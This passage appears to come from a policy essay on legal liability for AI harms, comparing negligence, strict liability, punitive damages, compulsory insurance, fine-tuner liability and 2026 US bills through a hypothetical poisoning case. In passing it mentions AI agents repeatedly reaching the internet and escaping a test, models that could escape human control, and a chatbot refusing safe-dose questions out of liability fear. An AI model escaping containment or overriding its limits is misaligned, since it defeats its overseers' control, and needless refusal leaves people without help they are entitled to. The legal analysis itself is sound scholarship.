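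Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless if a large risk remains, even when nobody can predict what form the harm will take. He cites a Pennsylvania decision holding that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

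The cricket club won that case, however, because batsmen so rarely hit balls out of the ground. Both decisions also depend on what the defendant knew or should have known about the size of the risk. Ramakrishnan's reply therefore works better against a company whose models keep surprising it, such as OpenAI after its agents had repeatedly reached the internet, than against one that had good reason to think its model was safe.

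Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions. OpenAI came close to the unpredictability argument when it blamed Adam Raine's "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, but that defence concerned the user's behaviour, not the model's.

### Strict liability for the most advanced developers

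In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities to advanced AI. He illustrates this kind of liability with a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. The neighbour has to pay, however good the cage was. Renee Henson makes a similar argument in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), pointing out that AI developers admit they do not know what their technology can do.

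In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that the central problem is that developers profit from advanced AI while other people bear much of the risk. He favors liability because it addresses this directly, by making developers pay for the harm.

Under this rule, the friend would not have to show that the model company had been careless. But US law normally limits this kind of strict liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. Someone who transports dynamite is strictly liable for an explosion, but not for running over a pedestrian. The poisoning would be covered if advanced AI is dangerous because it is unpredictable, but the friend would have to prove negligence if it is dangerous because it could help build weapons or escape human control.

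Ramakrishnan thinks courts would struggle to separate abnormally dangerous abilities from ordinary ones. An AI that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but one that only finds flaws in complicated software is harder to classify. US courts have also generally declined to apply the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, and many will not apply it to an activity in common use. Legislatures could change this.

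He also fears that strict liability would discourage useful products. Liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, and a chatbot company that had to pay for every overdose might make its model refuse to discuss safe doses. Weil responds that governments should subsidise the benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes. But as Ramakrishnan points out, a general subsidy would not stop the company from losing money on questions about doses, so the model might still refuse to answer them.

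This objection is strong for abilities the company knows about, because the company can restrict them. It is weaker for behaviour nobody has anticipated, which the company cannot switch off. It can only test more, monitor more or release more slowly, and those are the effects Weil wants.

Strict liability might also favour large firms. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that differing state liability rules would hurt smaller developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) disputes this. A small developer with few customers should face few claims, but a single large claim could bankrupt it. Applying strict liability only to the developers of the most advanced models would avoid most of this problem, unless those developers passed the cost on to smaller firms by contract.

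Open-weight models are a harder case for strict liability, because the developer would have to pay for harm caused by copies it no longer controls. Supporters can answer that the developer chose to publish the weights. But Ramakrishnan points out that it is harder to prove which model a hacker used when the developer has no API records, so a developer might reduce its liability by releasing the weights openly, which is riskier. In a negligence case, the developer would at least have to justify that choice.

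### Penalties for failing to look

Ramakrishnan's most worrying argument is that both strict liability and negligence may discourage companies from looking for dangers in their models. A company's research into those dangers can become evidence against it, as in Garcia's case against Google. If the research shows that the company knew about a danger, it could also lead to punitive damages, extra money awarded to punish and deter. Yet society relies heavily on AI developers to discover new risks.

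He suggests that legislatures could increase the damages if a developer failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or did not employ independent investigators. Directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not employed such investigators, or had not taken a safety measure that a comparable developer was already using. In the boiler case, the model company would have a reason to collect reports of wrongly closed messages, even though those reports might help the friend's lawyer.

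He doubts this would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks and let independent bodies check the work. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that strict rules might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

A company cannot lose more than it has, so liability gives it little reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose between three safety programmes, costing $10 million, $50 million and $200 million.

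The table adds the cost of each programme to the average cost of the disaster. The negligence column assumes that a court would consider the $50 million programme reasonable care.

| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Cost to society | Cost to company, strict liability | Cost to company, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million | $60 million |
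| $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Society would be best off with the $200 million programme, but under strict liability the company's cheapest choice is the $10 million one. Under negligence it would choose the $50 million programme, because that lets it escape liability. This supports Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence can work better when a company might go bankrupt. But his figures do not support his further claim that negligence would give the company a significant incentive to choose the most expensive programme. Even if only that programme counted as reasonable care, the company would do better to spend $10 million and risk losing everything.

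Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using punitive damages to charge companies for catastrophes before they happen. Suppose releasing a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $10 million. The release also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, which the company could pay for. If the smaller accident brought $1 billion in punitive damages, the company's expected cost from those damages would be $10 million, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

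A court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of the paper. He wants the damages to depend heavily on whether reducing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. A court would probably award little or nothing of this kind in the boiler case, since nothing about it suggests a wider catastrophe. The proposal fits the attack on Hugging Face much better, because agents that escape from a test could do far more damage next time.

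### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil also wants the law to require insurance for training and deploying advanced AI. In a February 2026 talk advertised by Harvard College (2026), he linked the amount of cover to how dangerous a model's capabilities might be. An insurer that covered the full $200 billion in Ramakrishnan's example would need to charge about $2 billion if the developer chose the $10 million safety programme, but only $200 million if it chose the best one, so the developer would have good reason to choose it. In practice, no insurer could cover that much, and none would know the probabilities.

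The nuclear industry has a partial solution. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can get. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all the operators contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses.

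The limit helps victims get paid quickly, but Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that it does not make an accident any smaller. They also point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate. They think AI companies should likewise be responsible for harm from their systems, even when others misuse them.

A shared pool would suit risks that nobody anticipated, because it could pay victims before anyone had worked out which company should have known. It would also give AI developers a financial reason to warn one another about dangerous faults common to many models, since each would have to help pay for the others' accidents.

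The comparison with nuclear power is less helpful for deciding who should contribute. A nuclear plant has one operator, while a general-purpose model may run inside thousands of products. International nuclear treaties generally make the operator solely liable to victims, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. If a law copied this rule and treated a landlord using a product built on the model as the operator, the model company would be protected from victims' claims as a supplier.

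A public compensation fund would avoid this question, because the friend would only have to show that the assistant caused the poisoning. Ramakrishnan sees a case for such a scheme if AI leads to widespread unemployment, but no obvious reason to limit it to injuries from AI. Someone poisoned because a human clerk closed the complaint would be just as ill. A taxpayer-funded scheme would also give the model company no reason to fix the fault. Weil's version would put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, so the money would at least come from the companies that caused harm.

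### A separate share for fine-tuners

All these schemes focus on the model company, although the software firm also changed the model. In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) argues that the law is wrong to treat fine-tuning as ordinary use, because it can change a model's abilities, behaviour and risks. Zhang calls this "capability reconfiguration" and proposes a separate form of liability based on what the fine-tuner controls. The fine-tuner would have to take care throughout fine-tuning, take separate responsibility for its data, disclose risks and keep records.

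In the boiler case, the software firm would be liable if its old repair records had taught the model to close repeated complaints and a reasonable fine-tuner should have expected this. The firm's duty to keep records would make the cause easier to trace. If the original model already closed repeated complaints, more of the blame would belong to the model company.

Under Zhang's test, a fine-tuner is responsible for harms that a reasonable fine-tuner should have foreseen, so a firm could not escape responsibility by never thinking about the problem. But a firm that fine-tuned a model on insecure code in January 2025 could still argue that nobody would have expected the model to recommend antifreeze. The proposal therefore assigns neglected risks to the fine-tuner but not the most surprising ones, unless a court describes the harm broadly.

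Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider rules that would apply before anyone is hurt. They show that such rules could cover many firms. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

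Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for everyone and require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification. Governments would regulate downstream developers directly only if modifications could make a risk unacceptable and the rules would meaningfully reduce that risk. The rules could require downstream developers to test modified models for new dangerous abilities and report incidents.

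The software firm in the boiler case would probably get only guidance. The model company might have to restrict how customers fine-tune its model or add stronger safeguards. Williams and colleagues accept that the company could not predict every modification and might block harmless ones to be safe. If the model's weights were open, the company would have to take these steps before release. Their proposal is sensible for a model that someone might turn into a weapon, but it does little for ordinary products that fail in unexpected ways.

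### Dividing the work between companies

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, would divide legal duties according to who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who can prevent it and who benefits. Model companies would test for general problems before release, and firms further along the chain would check the particular setting in which the model is used.

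The principles do not all assign the risk in the boiler case to the same company. The model company is the most capable of changing how the model merges messages. The software firm controls whether the assistant can close them, and the landlord can best foresee what a second complaint means. All three benefit. Teichmann does not rank the principles, so a regulator could use them to justify several different answers. They are still useful when nobody foresaw the harm, because a regulator can still assign the risk based on control, benefit and capability.

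Sharing responsibility can leave each company waiting for the others to act. Suppose a $30,000 test would prevent an average loss of $60,000, and three companies would each pay a third of any damages. The test would save each company only $20,000, so none of them would pay for it alone. They could split the cost, but only if one of them thought of the test and contacted the others.

Teichmann proposes assigning each company its own risk assessment, so that none can claim the harm was someone else's concern. Negligence law can also help, because a company that skipped a reasonable test may be liable even if the others skipped it too. Both approaches work best when someone can specify in advance what a company should assess or test.

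Teichmann also relies on the proposed AI Liability Directive to help people get compensation for breaches of these duties, but the European Commission had withdrawn the proposal the year before.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a July 2026 model bill for US states, combines several of these ideas. The institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI and wrote the bill to persuade legislatures.

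The bill would make the developer of an advanced model its legal manufacturer, on the grounds that developers are "best positioned to prevent harm". It defines advanced models broadly enough that the one in the boiler case might qualify. The developer could escape responsibility only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this alteration had caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as a substantial alteration, so the software firm's fine-tuning on old repair requests would not relieve the model company of responsibility.

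If the model was defective, the friend could claim the full amount from the model company, the cloud host, the software firm or the landlord, provided that company's own conduct was a sufficiently direct cause. Any company with money would then take a risk by waiting for the others. The companies could later divide the cost among themselves, partly according to how much each knew about the model's behaviour. The bill would also cancel contract terms that require customers to cover the developer's liability. It might cancel the liability caps in standard API contracts, but its wording on those is less clear.

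A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted unexpectedly, but the friend would still have to prove a defect under the state's ordinary product law. In many states, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, so foreseeability could become an issue again. Under the bill, courts would also have to consider the developer's testing, monitoring and safety procedures. These questions are close to asking whether the developer was careful, so the bill is less strict than it first appears.

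Developers would also remain responsible for open-weight models if they should have known that publishing the weights would enable a harmful modification. This is reasonable for future releases, because a developer can decide not to publish. But the bill would cover any harm that occurs after the bill takes effect, even if the model came out years earlier. For those models, liability could compensate victims and encourage developers to issue warnings, but it would come too late to influence the decision to publish.

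### What reached legislatures in 2026

California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy took effect in January, but it does not decide which company should pay. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would go further. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that it would treat chatbots as products and could make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. Legislators introduced the bill on 5 October, and it was still in committee in mid-November. It would create a duty to prevent injury to "a user", so it might not help the friend in the boiler case, who never used the assistant.

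U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with possible criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes her proposal as draft legislation. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability.

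None of these bills seems to have become law by early December. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a separate Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. If the override covered liability, it could block the New Jersey bill and any state law based on the Future of Life Institute's model.
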